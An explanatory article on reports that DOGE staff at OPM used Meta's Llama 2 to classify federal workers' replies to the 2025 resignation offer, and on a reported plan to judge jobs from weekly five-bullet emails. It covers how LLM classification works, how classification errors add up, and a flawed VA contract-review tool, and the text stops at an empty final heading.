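# DOGE's use of AI to sort federal workers' email replies

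## The two mass emails and the system that collected the replies

In early 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's central human resources agency, sent two mass emails to federal workers. OPM used the first, on 28 January, to offer workers the chance to resign and stay on the payroll until the end of September. It used the second, on 22 February, to ask each worker for about five bullet points on the past week's work. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk led in the first months of Donald Trump's second term, were working inside OPM at the time. News organisations linked both sets of replies to artificial intelligence.

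Wired reported in May 2025, based on documents, that DOGE staff had already used Meta's language model Llama 2 to sort replies to the resignation offer. Mezha's *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters* summarises that report. For the bullet-point email, NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, an NBC News story from 24 February, cites three unnamed sources who described a plan to have a language model judge from the replies whether jobs were mission-critical. Musk denied that any such model was needed.

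### How DOGE staff came to work at OPM

OPM sets personnel policy for the civil service and keeps many of its records, but it does not employ most of the people it wrote to. A nurse at a veterans' hospital, for example, works for the Department of Veterans Affairs and takes instructions from its managers.

Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025, mostly by renaming an existing technology unit, the US Digital Service, rather than by setting up an ordinary department. The order also set up a temporary organisation within the unit, which was to end on 4 July 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), required every agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. It also required agency heads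 to give the central DOGE office "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", as far as the law allowed.

On 9 June 2025, a federal court in New York described how newcomers gained access to OPM's systems. The case, *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, was one that unions brought over access to personnel data. On inauguration day, Charles Ezell, a career OPM employee, became acting director. Greg Hogan, who came from the driving-technology company comma.ai, took charge of information technology, and Amanda Scales, who had worked at Musk's AI company xAI, became chief of staff. Several engineers joined on temporary appointments of up to 180 days. That evening, OPM's technology staff received what an internal email described as a "911-esque call" to give six of the newcomers access to its systems. A week later, Ezell wrote that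 three more urgently needed access and would not have much time for presentations on what the systems were.

The engineers were officially OPM staff, but Ezell and Hogan called five of them "DOGE engineers", and four of those five drew no OPM salary, according to the American Federation of Government Employees' *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). That filing is one side's account, but it draws on personnel records. It also lists several of the engineers as detailed to DOGE during the same weeks. "DOGE used AI on the replies" and "OPM used AI on the replies" can therefore describe the same act by the same person.

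### A mailing list, some scripts and a mailbox

Before Trump's inauguration, OPM emailed federal workers through a commercial service, govDelivery, under a contract that limited volume, and could not have reached all of the roughly 2.3 million civilian employees at once, according to unnamed people cited in Nextgov/FCW's *OPM's new email system sparks questions about cyber compliance* (2025). Biden administration officials had considered building a system that could do so but dropped the idea because of its cost.

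The new leadership had the Government-Wide Email System, as OPM called it, running in four days. It was meant to email every civilian employee from a single address, HR@opm.gov, and collect the replies. On 23 January, OPM announced a test in its *Federal Government-Wide Email Communication Test* (2025). The first test message, on 24 January, asked recipients to reply "YES". Many suspected a phishing attempt and reported it to their IT departments. OPM's inspector general, the independent watchdog inside the agency, dates the second test to 26 January. Nextgov/FCW dates it to Saturday the 25th, and a letter from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2025) dates the arrival of the first messages to the 23rd.

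*Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025), from the OPM Office of the Inspector General, describes the system, which auditors saw demonstrated twice. OPM staff exported names and email addresses from a government-wide personnel database into a plain spreadsheet file and emailed it to the system's technical expert. The expert added the file to a script written in Python, a common programming language, on a workstation. Scripts on that workstation sent the messages through Microsoft's cloud services and analysed the responses. The system therefore included code that processed replies in bulk, whether or not the reports about language models are accurate.

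OPM acknowledged as much publicly in its *Privacy Impact Assessment for Government-Wide Email System (GWES)* (2025), a statement of what personal information the system collects, why, and how the agency protects it. In the version dated 28 February, OPM wrote that its employees "programmatically evaluate responses", both to check that the system worked and to analyse the substance of the replies, and that it might use replies in personnel decisions. OPM did not specify the method, and its wording would cover either a language model or a ten-line script that searches for a keyword.

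Wired reported that Riccardo Biasini, a former Tesla engineer, helped build the system. OPM's privacy assessment lists Biasini, by then a senior adviser to the agency's director, as the contact point, and the Revolving Door Project (2026), a campaign group critical of DOGE, describes Biasini as the system's manager. The auditors did not name the expert whose workstation ran the scripts. The American Federation of Government Employees lists two other DOGE engineers, Gavin Kliger and Nikhil Rajpal, as having access to the system's mailbox.

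The main dates, all in 2025, run as follows.

- 20 January: Trump creates DOGE, and new leaders take over at OPM.
- 24 and 26 January: OPM sends the two test messages.
- 27 January: a lawyer for unnamed employees asks a judge to halt the system, as AJ Vicens reported for Reuters.
- 28 January: OPM sends the resignation offer.
- 5 February: government lawyers file a first privacy assessment in that lawsuit.
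- 22 February: OPM sends the first request for five bullet points, and repeats it weekly.
- 24 February: replies fall due, and NBC News publishes its report.
- 22 May: Wired publishes its report on Llama 2.
- 5 August: OPM's new director, Scott Kupor, announces the end of the weekly request.
- 8 August: Hogan shuts the system down "effective immediately" and says that officials will have authority to dispose of its copies of the records.

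### What OPM asked, and how workers were to answer

The resignation offer went out under the subject line "Fork in the Road" to about two million people, according to Fortune (2025). OPM told them that most agencies would probably shrink, that most remote workers would have to return to the office five days a week, and that it could not give "full assurance" about anyone's job. Those who resigned would keep their pay and benefits until 30 September, regardless of their workload, and would not have to come into the office. The offer excluded military personnel, postal workers, people in immigration enforcement and national security, and anyone else an agency chose to leave out.

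Under the instructions preserved in OPM's *Original Email to Employees* (2025), workers could accept the resignation offer by replying from a .gov or .mil account with the word "Resign" in the body. OPM would then pass the acceptance to the worker's agency. The deadline was 6 February, according to a captured web page, OPM's *Fork in the Road* (2025). About 75,000 people accepted, a little under 4 per cent of those who received the offer.

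The replies were bound to differ. The text that ClearanceJobs (2025) published gave a different way to accept, which was to send a new email to HR@opm.gov with "Resign" in the subject line. In its answers to common questions, OPM also said that people near retirement could write "resign and retire". Workers could also reply with a question, a refusal or an insult. OPM had said in the offer that it would not review or forward replies that did anything other than accept, but a person or a program first had to identify those replies.

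The second email came on a Saturday with the subject line "What did you do last week?" OPM asked workers to reply by 11:59 p.m. on Monday with "approx. 5 bullets of what you accomplished last week" and to copy their managers. It told them to leave out classified information, links and attachments. NBC's sources connected the ban on links and attachments to the plan to put the text through an AI system, though concern about malicious files would also have been reason enough for it.

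It was unclear from the start whether employees had to answer. Musk had posted on X shortly beforehand that "failure to respond will be taken as a resignation", but OPM's email did not include that threat. OPM's privacy assessment of 5 February had described replies to these mass messages as "explicitly voluntary", according to *'What did you do last week?' email stokes confusion and anger* (2025), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. By Monday OPM was telling agencies that replying was voluntary and that not replying did not count as resigning. The FBI, the State Department and the Defense Department told their staff to hold off. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to reply, then warned them that "malign foreign actors" might read what they wrote. The first week's replies were therefore bound to have large gaps, which reflected department heads' orders more than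 the work employees did.

Both requests had a precedent at Twitter. In November 2022, weeks after buying the company, Musk sent its staff an email headed "A Fork in the Road", telling them to commit to being "extremely hardcore" or leave with three months' severance, as Ordonez (2022) reported in *Commit 'hardcore' or leave, Elon Musk tells Twitter employees*. Twitter employees had to click "yes" on a link to stay, according to a CNN report carried as ABC17 News' *Elon Musk gives ultimatum to Twitter employees*, whereas federal workers who ignored the resignation offer kept their jobs. Musk's post about the bullet points would have treated not replying as resigning, as at Twitter, if OPM had stood behind it. The bullet points also resembled an earlier request to Twitter engineers. NBC Bay Area recalled that Musk's team had asked them to print out a month's code for review, then reportedly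 abandoned the reviews and had managers rank their staff instead.

### How a language model sorts email

A large language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can read, write and classify text. Classifying means assigning each text one of a fixed set of labels, which takes very little programming with a language model.

Someone writes a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary English. For the resignation offer, they might write that the text below is an employee's reply to an offer of deferred resignation, and that the answer must be "accepts", "declines" or "other". A short script pastes the first email under the prompt and sends both to the model. The model calculates which word is most likely to come next and returns it. The script checks that the word is one of the three allowed, records it in a table beside the sender's address and moves on to the next email.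 The model retains nothing from one email to the next. After the last email, the script counts the labels.

Most replies to the resignation offer would not have needed a language model, because a search for "resign" finds every message that consists of that word. The search would wrongly count "I have no intention of resigning" as an acceptance (a false positive) and miss "I'll take the offer" (a false negative). A language model usually gets both of these right because it processes the whole sentence. But its label is still a prediction, and it comes without a reason. A small change in the prompt can change the label on borderline messages, so the usual precaution is to have people label a sample by hand and compare their labels with the model's.

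The same script will run with any labels. Someone could replace "accepts" and "declines" with "mission-critical" and "not mission-critical" in a minute, and the model would return one of the new labels even if an employee's five bullet points didn't contain enough information to choose between them.

DOGE is known to have built a tool of this general type to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica obtained the tool's prompts and code, and experts who examined them found, among other flaws, that the code relied on older general-purpose models unsuited to the task. Sahil Lavingia, who worked at DOGE for nearly two months, told ProPublica, "I'm sure mistakes were made."

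### Running a model locally

Where the text of the emails goes depends on where the model runs. Companies keep many of the best-known models on their own servers. To use one, the script sends each email over the internet to the company, whose computers return a label. The company then holds the text at least briefly, and its contract with the customer governs whether it may store the text, let staff look at it or train on it.

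Llama 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and run it on their own machines. The model then needs no internet connection, and Meta receives neither the emails nor the labels. According to Mezha's summary of Wired's report, DOGE ran Llama 2 locally and did not send the replies over the internet for analysis.

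Running the model locally removes one way the text could leave the government, but it does not limit who inside the agency can open the messages, how many copies they make or what they do with the labels. The rest of the system was not local, since the replies had arrived by email and OPM was already keeping them in Microsoft's applications.

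## Llama 2 and the replies to the resignation offer

### What Wired reported

The evidence that a language model sorted replies to the resignation offer comes from one article, Wired's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*. It was published on 22 May 2025, nearly four months after the offer went out. Wired's reporters, who had seen documents about the work, wrote that DOGE affiliates inside OPM "tested and used" Meta's Llama 2 to review and classify the replies to find out how many people had accepted. The model appeared to have run locally. Meta and OPM did not respond to requests for comment.

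"Used" means more than a plan or an experiment, but it leaves open how much DOGE staff relied on the model. They could have run it once over a few thousand messages and then gone back to a keyword search, or used its labels to compile OPM's whole list of resignations.

The prompt, the set of labels and the size of the model are not public. There is also no public record of an accuracy test, of a person checking the labels, or of a label reaching an individual's personnel file. "Tested" might mean that someone compared a few hundred labels with the emails, or only made sure the script ran. Outside experts examined the code of the contract-review tool ProPublica wrote about, but they cannot examine this code, so they have to reason from what is known about Llama 2 and how hard the task was.

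### An 18-month-old model that anyone could download

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes three public sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a plain version and a chat version tuned for dialogue. The size DOGE used would affect both the hardware it needed and the quality of the labels. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the smallest model needs about 14 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good workstation. The largest needs about 140 gigabytes, or several data-centre graphics cards, unless it is compressed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, the smallest model scored 45.3 per cent and the largest 68.9, compared with about 25 for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4, already on sale at the time, scored 86.4.

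Llama 2 can process about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, or roughly 3,000 English words. The instruction, the email and the answer must fit within that limit, which is enough for almost any reply to the offer. The model's main training data ended in September 2022, so it contained nothing about DOGE or deferred resignation. That matters little because the instruction and the email contained all the information needed to sort a reply.

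DOGE needed no consent from Meta beyond the standard licence, which allowed research and commercial use but prohibited, among other things, unlawful uses and use in languages other than English. Meta may not have known about the OPM project. It later agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, to offer Llama to agencies for free. According to FedScoop's *OPM makes Copilot, ChatGPT available to its workforce*, GSA stressed that agencies would "retain full control over data processing and storage", though an agency running a downloaded copy of Llama 2 on its own machines already had that control.

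Musk's company xAI makes a rival model called Grok, but DOGE staff probably used a Meta model because they could not have run the current Grok models locally. In January 2025 xAI had not released those models' parameters. It had published an earlier model, Grok-1, in March 2024, but that model had 314 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the largest Llama 2, and xAI had not tuned it for dialogue. DOGE staff also used other companies' models in the chatbot they gave GSA workers in early 2025, which offered two of Anthropic's Claude models and Meta's Llama 3.2, according to Engadget's *DOGE has reportedly started rolling out a custom chatbot*.

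The choice of Llama 2 over its successors is harder to explain. By January 2025 Meta had released Llama 3 and three updates to it, also free to download, and the smaller ones would have run on the same sort of machine. Someone may simply have already had a working copy of the old model.

### How hard the sorting was

A keyword search would have been enough for most acceptances, and anyone could check why it classified a reply as it did. But it would have to ignore the original email, which most mail programs copy underneath a reply. OPM's message was about a thousand words long, used "resign" repeatedly, and included a ready-made letter in the first person with the line "I am certain of my decision to resign". A search through the full text of a reply would therefore count "No thanks" as an acceptance. A language model can make the same mistake, because unless the script removes the quoted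 text, the model receives a two-word refusal followed by a complete letter of resignation. The script also has to check the subject line, because OPM told latecomers on its web page to put "resign" there.

The remaining replies are where a language model could help. Some invented examples:

- "Can I resign if I'm about to go on parental leave?" is a question.
- "I'll resign if you can show me the money is there after March" is conditional.
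- "I resign myself to four more years of this" is a joke.
- "Please ignore my last email" withdraws an acceptance sent an hour earlier.

Llama 2 would probably have labeled a reply that asked a question correctly. A conditional reply has no correct label until someone decides what counts as accepting the offer. An employee who accepts and later withdraws is a problem for the script, because the same person then has two labels. A careful design would use a keyword rule to sort the one-word replies and send the rest to a person, perhaps with a model's label as a first guess.

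*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that Llama 2's labels could depend on trivial features of the prompt. The study tested all three public sizes of Llama 2, along with three other models, on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks. It kept the instruction and worked examples the same and changed only the layout: capital letters, spacing, line breaks, or the mark between "Passage" and the text. For each task, it tried ten plausible layouts and subtracted the worst accuracy from the best. The median gap, across models and numbers of worked examples, was 7.5 percentage points. On a fifth of the tasks, the gap was at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting. The largest gap was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter model.

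Larger models and extra examples in the prompt did not remove the problem. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so a prompt tested on a newer system had to be tested again on Llama 2.

These results are for models from 2023 and should not be applied to current ones. Many of the tasks were also harder than finding a resignation, such as sorting short passages into four types of stereotype. Llama 2 would probably classify a one-word "Resign" correctly despite most changes of layout, but the same cannot be assumed for the conditional replies and the jokes. Touvron and colleagues advised developers to test and tune Llama 2 for their application before deploying it.

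### An accurate count with the wrong names

How much the errors mattered depends on what OPM did with the labels. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 replies arrive, 75,000 of them are acceptances, and the model labels 98 per cent of each kind correctly.

| | Labelled "accepts" | Labelled anything else | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acceptances | 73,500 | 1,500 | 75,000 |
| Other replies | 500 | 24,500 | 25,000 |
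| Total | 74,000 | 26,000 | 100,000 |

The model misses 1,500 acceptances and wrongly counts 500 other replies as acceptances, so 2,000 people have the wrong label. Its count of 74,000 is only 1,000 too low because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. They would cancel out completely if the model got only 94 per cent of the other replies right. It would then wrongly count 1,500 of them, and the total would be exactly 75,000 with 3,000 people mislabelled.

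Someone who knows the error rates can also correct the model's count. If *A* is the true number of acceptances, the model's count is 0.98*A* + 0.02(100,000 − *A*), which simplifies to 0.96*A* + 2,000. Setting that equal to 74,000 gives *A* = 75,000. This recovers the right total, but someone would still have to read the emails to identify the 2,000 people whose replies the model misclassified.

The 98 per cent accuracy is an assumption, and a poor prompt layout could lower it. If accuracy fell by 7.5 points, the median gap Sclar and colleagues found between layouts, the count would be 70,250 and 9,500 people would have the wrong label. A press office could accept a total that is 6 per cent too low, but a human resources department could not work from a list with that many wrong labels.

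Wired described the purpose as counting, but OPM also needed a list of names to send to the workers' agencies, whose human resources staff would then contact the workers about the paperwork. It is not public whether the list was compiled from Llama 2's labels, by keyword search or by reading the replies.

If the list did come from the labels, a worker whom the model had wrongly counted as resigning would have had some protection, because human resources staff would have sent papers to sign and the worker could have objected. OPM's *Actions to Take After Closure of the Deferred Resignation Program* told other agencies to explain a 45-day period for considering the agreement and a seven-day period for revoking it.

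That protection was uncertain from the start. Before the original deadline, an OPM spokeswoman said only that workers "may sign" a contract, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration looks to reassure federal employees that resignation offer is real*. In AFGE's *Amended Complaint* (2025), the unions that sued over the programme alleged that OPM had treated the offer as accepted in full as soon as a worker replied "Resign".

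A worker whose acceptance the model had missed would have been worse off, because no one would have written to tell them. In the example above, this error is three times as common as the other.

### How many people accepted

A court challenge briefly paused the original deadline, and OPM closed the programme on the evening of 12 February with about 75,000 acceptances. An OPM spokesperson told HR Dive that the administration had expected 5 to 10 per cent of federal employees to take the offer. That would have been at least 115,000 people. Asked about the shortfall, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt replied, "I'm not so sure that we didn't hit the numbers we wanted", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 75,000 federal employees take Trump resignation offer*.

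Later totals are about twice as high, mainly because agencies ran further rounds of the offer themselves. In July 2025, an administration official told ABC News (2025) that more than 154,000 people had taken the offer, including those who accepted agency offers through June. Government Executive (2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted nearly 144,000 employees accepted into the program in the first half of 2025. OPM's own count is lower and comes from processed personnel records. *Last Year's Workforce Reductions Were Real*, an OPM statement from August 2026, gives 139,928, and OPM's *Workforce Changes* gives 141,084, with data as of September 2026. OPM expects to add more as agencies finish their paperwork.

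Of these figures, only the 75,000 measures roughly what Llama 2 was reportedly counting, and it is not public whether the model helped produce it. The later totals cannot be used to check the model's accuracy, because they include people who never replied to the January email and leave out some who did.

Even a perfect classifier would have counted more acceptances than resignations, because some employees who accepted the offer were exempt from it. Federal News Network's *Agency exemptions to OPM’s deferred resignation offer come into focus* (2025) reports that US Citizenship and Immigration Services told its staff that the agency was exempt and that anyone who had already opted in should do nothing, because it "will not accept your resignation". Liz Goggin, a social worker at the Department of Veterans Affairs, replied "resign", received an automated receipt and told her supervisor. A few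 days later the department told her that social workers were exempt, as she recounted in WBHM's *A federal worker tried to take Trump’s ‘Fork’ resignation offer*. The correct label for her email would have been "accepts", even though she kept her job.

### Workers whose resignations went wrong

Many workers had trouble with the programme, and some of their cases resemble what would have happened if a reply had not been labelled as a resignation. Dave Elmstrom, a probationary employee at the Department of Agriculture, replied "resign" on 5 February and was fired eight days later, supposedly for poor performance. A newspaper then asked OPM about cases like his, and hours later he was told that the government had accepted his resignation after all. The Washington Post's *These feds took Trump's 'fork' deal. Then they got fired* found similar firings at several agencies.

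The Post's reporting suggests a cause other than mislabeled replies. Officials at the Department of Agriculture and the Federal Emergency Management Agency told probationary staff they were ineligible, while OPM said they had always been eligible. A lawyer for civil servants thought agencies had probably failed to compare their lists of people to fire with their lists of people who had resigned. There is good evidence that OPM recorded one acceptance correctly. A Small Business Administration employee accepted the offer, lost her job a day later, and then learned that OPM had sent a formal agreement to her work email account, which she could no longer open.

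Some of the cases in AFGE's complaint are more ambiguous. A Department of Agriculture employee replied on 10 February, heard nothing from OPM and lost her job four days later. A Veterans Affairs employee also heard nothing and found out on Reddit that her position was exempt. A worker would also hear nothing if a classifier had missed her reply. But the Department of Agriculture later cited the first woman's appointment type and funding source as the reasons, and the exemption is enough to explain the second case.

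The unions did not blame a model for any of these cases. They filed the complaint on 31 March 2025, almost two months before Wired published its story, so they may not have known about the model.

The complaint and the Post's article describe no worker who was recorded as resigning without having replied, or who tried to withdraw and was refused. Some reversals came from the government. By September 2025 the Labor Department was considering cancelling about 100 deferred resignations in "mission-critical roles", and the Internal Revenue Service was hiring back some of the 26,000 employees who had accepted the offer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Chief Says Resignations Cut Too Deep for Some Agencies*. Those agencies had lost people they turned out to need, a problem with the offer itself that would have arisen however OPM sorted the replies.

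## The reported plan to judge jobs from five bullet points

Wired had documents about work that DOGE staff had already done on the resignation replies, but the reporting on the five-bullet email describes only a plan. On Monday 24 February 2025, hours before the replies were due, NBC News reported that three people with knowledge of the system expected the replies to go into a large language model. The model would determine "whether someone's work is mission-critical or not", according to the story as carried by NBC Bay Area.

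NBC did not name the model or explain what would happen to an employee whose work the model labelled as not mission-critical. OPM did not immediately answer when NBC asked whether people would also review the replies. The White House declined to comment. The only hint of the plan in OPM's email was the ban on links and attachments.

To NBC, a remark by House Speaker Mike Johnson that day seemed to confirm the reports of AI use. Johnson said Musk had "created these algorithms that are constantly crawling through the data" inside the agencies. This is weak evidence, because Johnson was repeating what Musk had told him about DOGE's work in general and did not mention the emails. DOGE had other data projects at the time. The Washington Post had reported that month that DOGE was using AI to analyse spending at the Education Department.

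Musk's record at Twitter makes part of the plan more plausible. Employees there also sent weekly updates. *The federal '5 things' emails have fallen apart*, by Natanson, Siddiqui and Davies in The Washington Post, cites a person familiar with the practice who said that managers went back to the updates when choosing whom to lay off. Christopher Stanley, the engineer who reviewed those updates, followed Musk into government. But people rather than AI read the updates at Twitter.

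### Musk's denial and OPM's "No plans"

Musk made his denial in a reply to Garry Tan, a venture capitalist. Tan had shared a post that called the exercise "performance art" because DOGE could never read all the replies. He wrote that most people did not understand that language models "have changed the nature of management already", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk makes an admission about the productivity email*. Musk answered early on Monday that no language model was needed, because the email was "basically a check to see if the employee had a pulse".

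Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses* treats Musk's "No LLM needed here" as a rebuttal of NBC. But Musk was answering Tan, and he seems to have written it hours before NBC's story appeared. He was also describing what the exercise required, which leaves open whether someone on his staff meant to put the replies through a model anyway. The pulse explanation also doesn't account for why the email asked for five bullet points and a copy to the manager. OPM had already run a pulse check in January by asking every employee to reply "YES".

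On the day NBC published, OPM officials briefed personnel chiefs from across the government, and someone asked what would be done with the information. Meeting notes obtained by Natanson and colleagues record the reply as "No plans". The notes do not make clear which OPM official was speaking. The official could have said this honestly without knowing what the DOGE engineers in the same building intended.

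In a memo of the same date, *Guidance on Government-wide email What did you do last week?*, Ezell (2025) told agencies to review the replies themselves, with a copy going to OPM, and let agency leaders decide what to do about people who had not answered. The memo mentions neither AI nor mission-critical work. Ezell does suggest that agencies build the bullets into their regular reporting to get an "enterprise-wide view of workforce achievements and organizational trends", and a language model could help produce such an overview.

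Three months later, Wired reported no evidence that anyone had used Llama 2 on the bullet points, according to ITC.ua's summary of the article, although some employees believed that DOGE staff might have reused the code. Reusing it would have been easy, but the employees were guessing.

OPM's new director, Scott Kupor, gave the closest thing to an official answer in late July 2025. When a reporter asked whether AI had analysed the emails, he replied, "I would say very light" (FedScoop, *OPM's Scott Kupor*). He thought there was "probably some summarization activity" but was not sure that anyone had attempted a deep analysis. He said OPM had mostly collected the replies and forwarded them to agencies that wanted them.

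With this remark, Kupor, the head of the agency that held the replies, admitted that AI had probably been used on them. His account is second-hand, since he had been in the job for two weeks and DOGE's people had left OPM by then. That same month he called the processing of the replies "very manual" and "not efficient", according to a Reuters story that KSL published as *Trump administration formally axes Elon Musk's 'five things' email*. Both remarks could be true if a few employees had pasted batches of emails into a model for a summary, but they are hard to reconcile with a system that scored every federal job each week.

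Days after NBC's report, the legal group Democracy Forward opened an investigation into the use of AI on the replies, according to Common Dreams. Another non-profit, Citizens for Constitutional Integrity, sued for the emails and in 2026 released about 200 replies from OPM employees. It estimated that 2.9 million more were outstanding across the government, according to a Business Insider story reposted as SarkariForms' *'Political stunts' and 'efforts to humiliate'*. A judge has ordered OPM to hand over about 250 of its own replies a month, so the remaining 3,000 or so will take about a year. Even the full set would show only what a model could have been given. Establishing whether the analysis took place would require the prompts, the output or testimony from the people who ran it, and none of these is public.

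### What five bullet points reveal about a job

A reply to the five-bullet email doesn't show whether a job is mission-critical, because that depends on facts outside the email: what the agency must do by law, who else can do the work, and what would go wrong if nobody did. A reply to the resignation offer usually states whether the employee accepts, so a person can read "I'll take the offer" and check the model's label in a second.

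A hypothetical employee writes that she attended four meetings, reviewed two reports, updated a spreadsheet, answered queries from field offices and finished a training course. The same bullets could come from the only person who tracks faults in a type of air traffic radar or from someone whose office duplicates the one next door. Some essential work also leaves little trace in an ordinary week. Someone who coordinates the response to dam failures may spend most of the year revising plans.

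Whether a job is necessary also depends on how many people do it. If ten people inspect the same meat plants, the inspections may be essential while the tenth inspector is not. The model cannot detect this if a script sends it one email at a time, as in the sorting described earlier. Someone would have to add staffing data and the agency's legal duties to each prompt, and the bullets would then add very little to the assessment.

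Neither OPM nor DOGE published a definition of "mission-critical" for this purpose, so there were no correct answers to test a model against, though partial tests were still possible. Two managers could have labelled the same few hundred replies independently, and if they often disagreed, the category was too vague for a model to apply. DOGE staff could also have had the model label one employee's replies from several different weeks. If her job stayed the same but the label changed, the label reflected that week's tasks rather than the job.

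Even an accurate classifier would have flagged many necessary jobs. NBC reported that Musk's push aimed to cut up to 10 per cent of the workforce. If a million people replied, the government could do without 10 per cent of their jobs, and the model classified 90 per cent of both the dispensable and the necessary jobs correctly, it would flag 90,000 of the 100,000 dispensable jobs and 90,000 of the 900,000 necessary ones. Half the names on the list would be there by mistake.

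Tan does answer the complaint about volume. At one minute each, a million replies would take about 16,700 hours to read, or roughly eight years of full-time work, and the next million would arrive a week later. A language model can process that much text and fairly summarize what, for example, the Forest Service's employees reported doing. Such models would be well suited to the light use that Kupor described.

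AI's ability to read more replies does not answer an objection from Meredith Broussard, a data journalism professor at New York University. "The machine always gives an answer," she said in Axios' *DOGE's "AI-first" strategy courts disaster* (2025), but the answer "is not necessarily correct". She was speaking four days before OPM sent the five-bullet email, about a tool she thought DOGE was probably building to take in government documents and suggest cuts. Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, added that he had little trust in DOGE to test its systems carefully.

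In the same article, Dmitry Shevelenko, chief business officer of the AI search company Perplexity, supported using AI to streamline government. He argued that a precise prompt could do "80% of that initial work faster" and produce a target list, which people would then have to check. That is reasonable for spending, because a reviewer can look up a contract. But to check whether a job is necessary, a reviewer would have to ask the employee's manager, who could have answered without the model. A more capable model would write better summaries, but it would still have only the same five bullet points to work from.

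### Who replied, and what they wrote

The replies were also a poor sample of the government's work. Michigan Public reported that the departments of Homeland Security and Energy joined Defense and State in telling their employees not to respond. Homeland Security's instruction reversed what two of its agencies had already told their staff. The Justice Department said its employees did not need to answer, while the Transportation Department told its employees to reply. An analysis would therefore have had the least information about defence, diplomacy and law enforcement, which most people consider essential.

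Some agencies also shaped the wording of replies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) changed its instructions twice, finally leaving staff free to reply or not. It advised anyone who did reply to keep the answer general, according to NTD's *OPM Tells Federal Agencies That Employee Response to Its Mass Email*. Managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent their staff template replies to make the task easier. A vague reply from an HHS employee might show only that she had followed instructions, and an AI model comparing EPA replies might have been comparing copies of the same template.

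The White House said that fewer than half of federal workers had responded, according to *Federal workers start to get a new email demanding their accomplishments* (Megerian, Gomez Licon and Lee, 2025). But at a cabinet meeting on 26 February, Trump warned that the roughly one million who had not answered were "on the bubble", according to OPB's *DOGE expects to send another round of emails to federal workers* (2025). That would mean that more than half of the roughly 2.3 million civilian employees had answered. By either account, about a million or more workers had sent no text to analyse.

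Most of the replies released in 2026 were plain accounts of the week's work, but those came from OPM, which was running the exercise. Elsewhere, many workers soon stopped writing anything new. Natanson and colleagues interviewed three dozen managers and employees in the spring of 2025 and heard from several who sent the same text every week with small changes. A Food and Drug Administration employee kept his bullets vague to protect confidential drug applications. Some Agriculture Department staff replied in Russian. An employee at the Department of Housing and Urban Development had ChatGPT write 10 to 20 pages of nonsense to send each week. By contrast, a worker at a Veterans Affairs office in Florida, whose bosses had warned her about not replying, wrote a fresh message every time, hoping it would help her keep her job. Her replies might have helped a model identify her as diligent, but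 the effort she put into them was little evidence of whether her post was needed.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

DOGE used an AI tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs to make a similar judgement about which contracts to cancel, and the tool's prompts are public. Sahil Lavingia, who wrote it, was a software engineer with no background in health care or government. He joined the department on 17 March 2025 and finished the first version the next day, with help from AI. Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 of them by hand in that time, though the department put the number at 76,000.

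The tool worked in two passes. In the first, a model from OpenAI extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that could be cancelled. The model was supposed to spare contracts for direct patient care and flag those that were several layers removed from it or covered work the department's staff could do themselves. In both passes, it received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the department already had a contract for it.

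The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found errors in both passes. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in a public database. It labeled internet service for the department's offices "munchable" on the grounds that an internet connection is not patient care. It gave the same label to a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model had extracted no details from that contract, and its stated reason was that there was no evidence of "direct clinical support".

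Much of the trouble came from the prompt, which did not define "core medical" services or a "necessary consultant", or explain which contracts the law required. Lavingia had revised it after earlier runs, but every clarification ProPublica found dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts, rather than contracts it had flagged wrongly.

Lavingia accepted that the code had flaws. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said he had passed his list to the department's employees, that they had corrected errors, and that no contract ended without human review. The department defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent" and described several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff. Employees said the reviews of earlier DOGE lists, before Lavingia arrived, were less careful. They said they sometimes had only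 hours to defend a contract and, according to one internal email, had to do so in 255 characters or fewer.

It is unclear how much harm the tool did. The department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of them were on the tool's list. One of those paid to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. ProPublica did not estimate what share of the 2,000 flags were wrong, and people could reasonably disagree about many of the contracts.

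Lavingia's tool shows that, within weeks of NBC's report, someone at DOGE was willing to have a model decide what a department could do without, using loosely defined terms and very little testing. He wrote it in March for a different agency and a different kind of document, so it is not evidence that DOGE ran a similar tool on the emails. It also supports Broussard's point, since the model confidently labeled the ceiling lifts with almost no information. Five bullet points would usually have given it less information than the opening pages of a contract, and a reviewer would have had no public database in which to check its answer about an employee's job.

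### How the weekly emails ended

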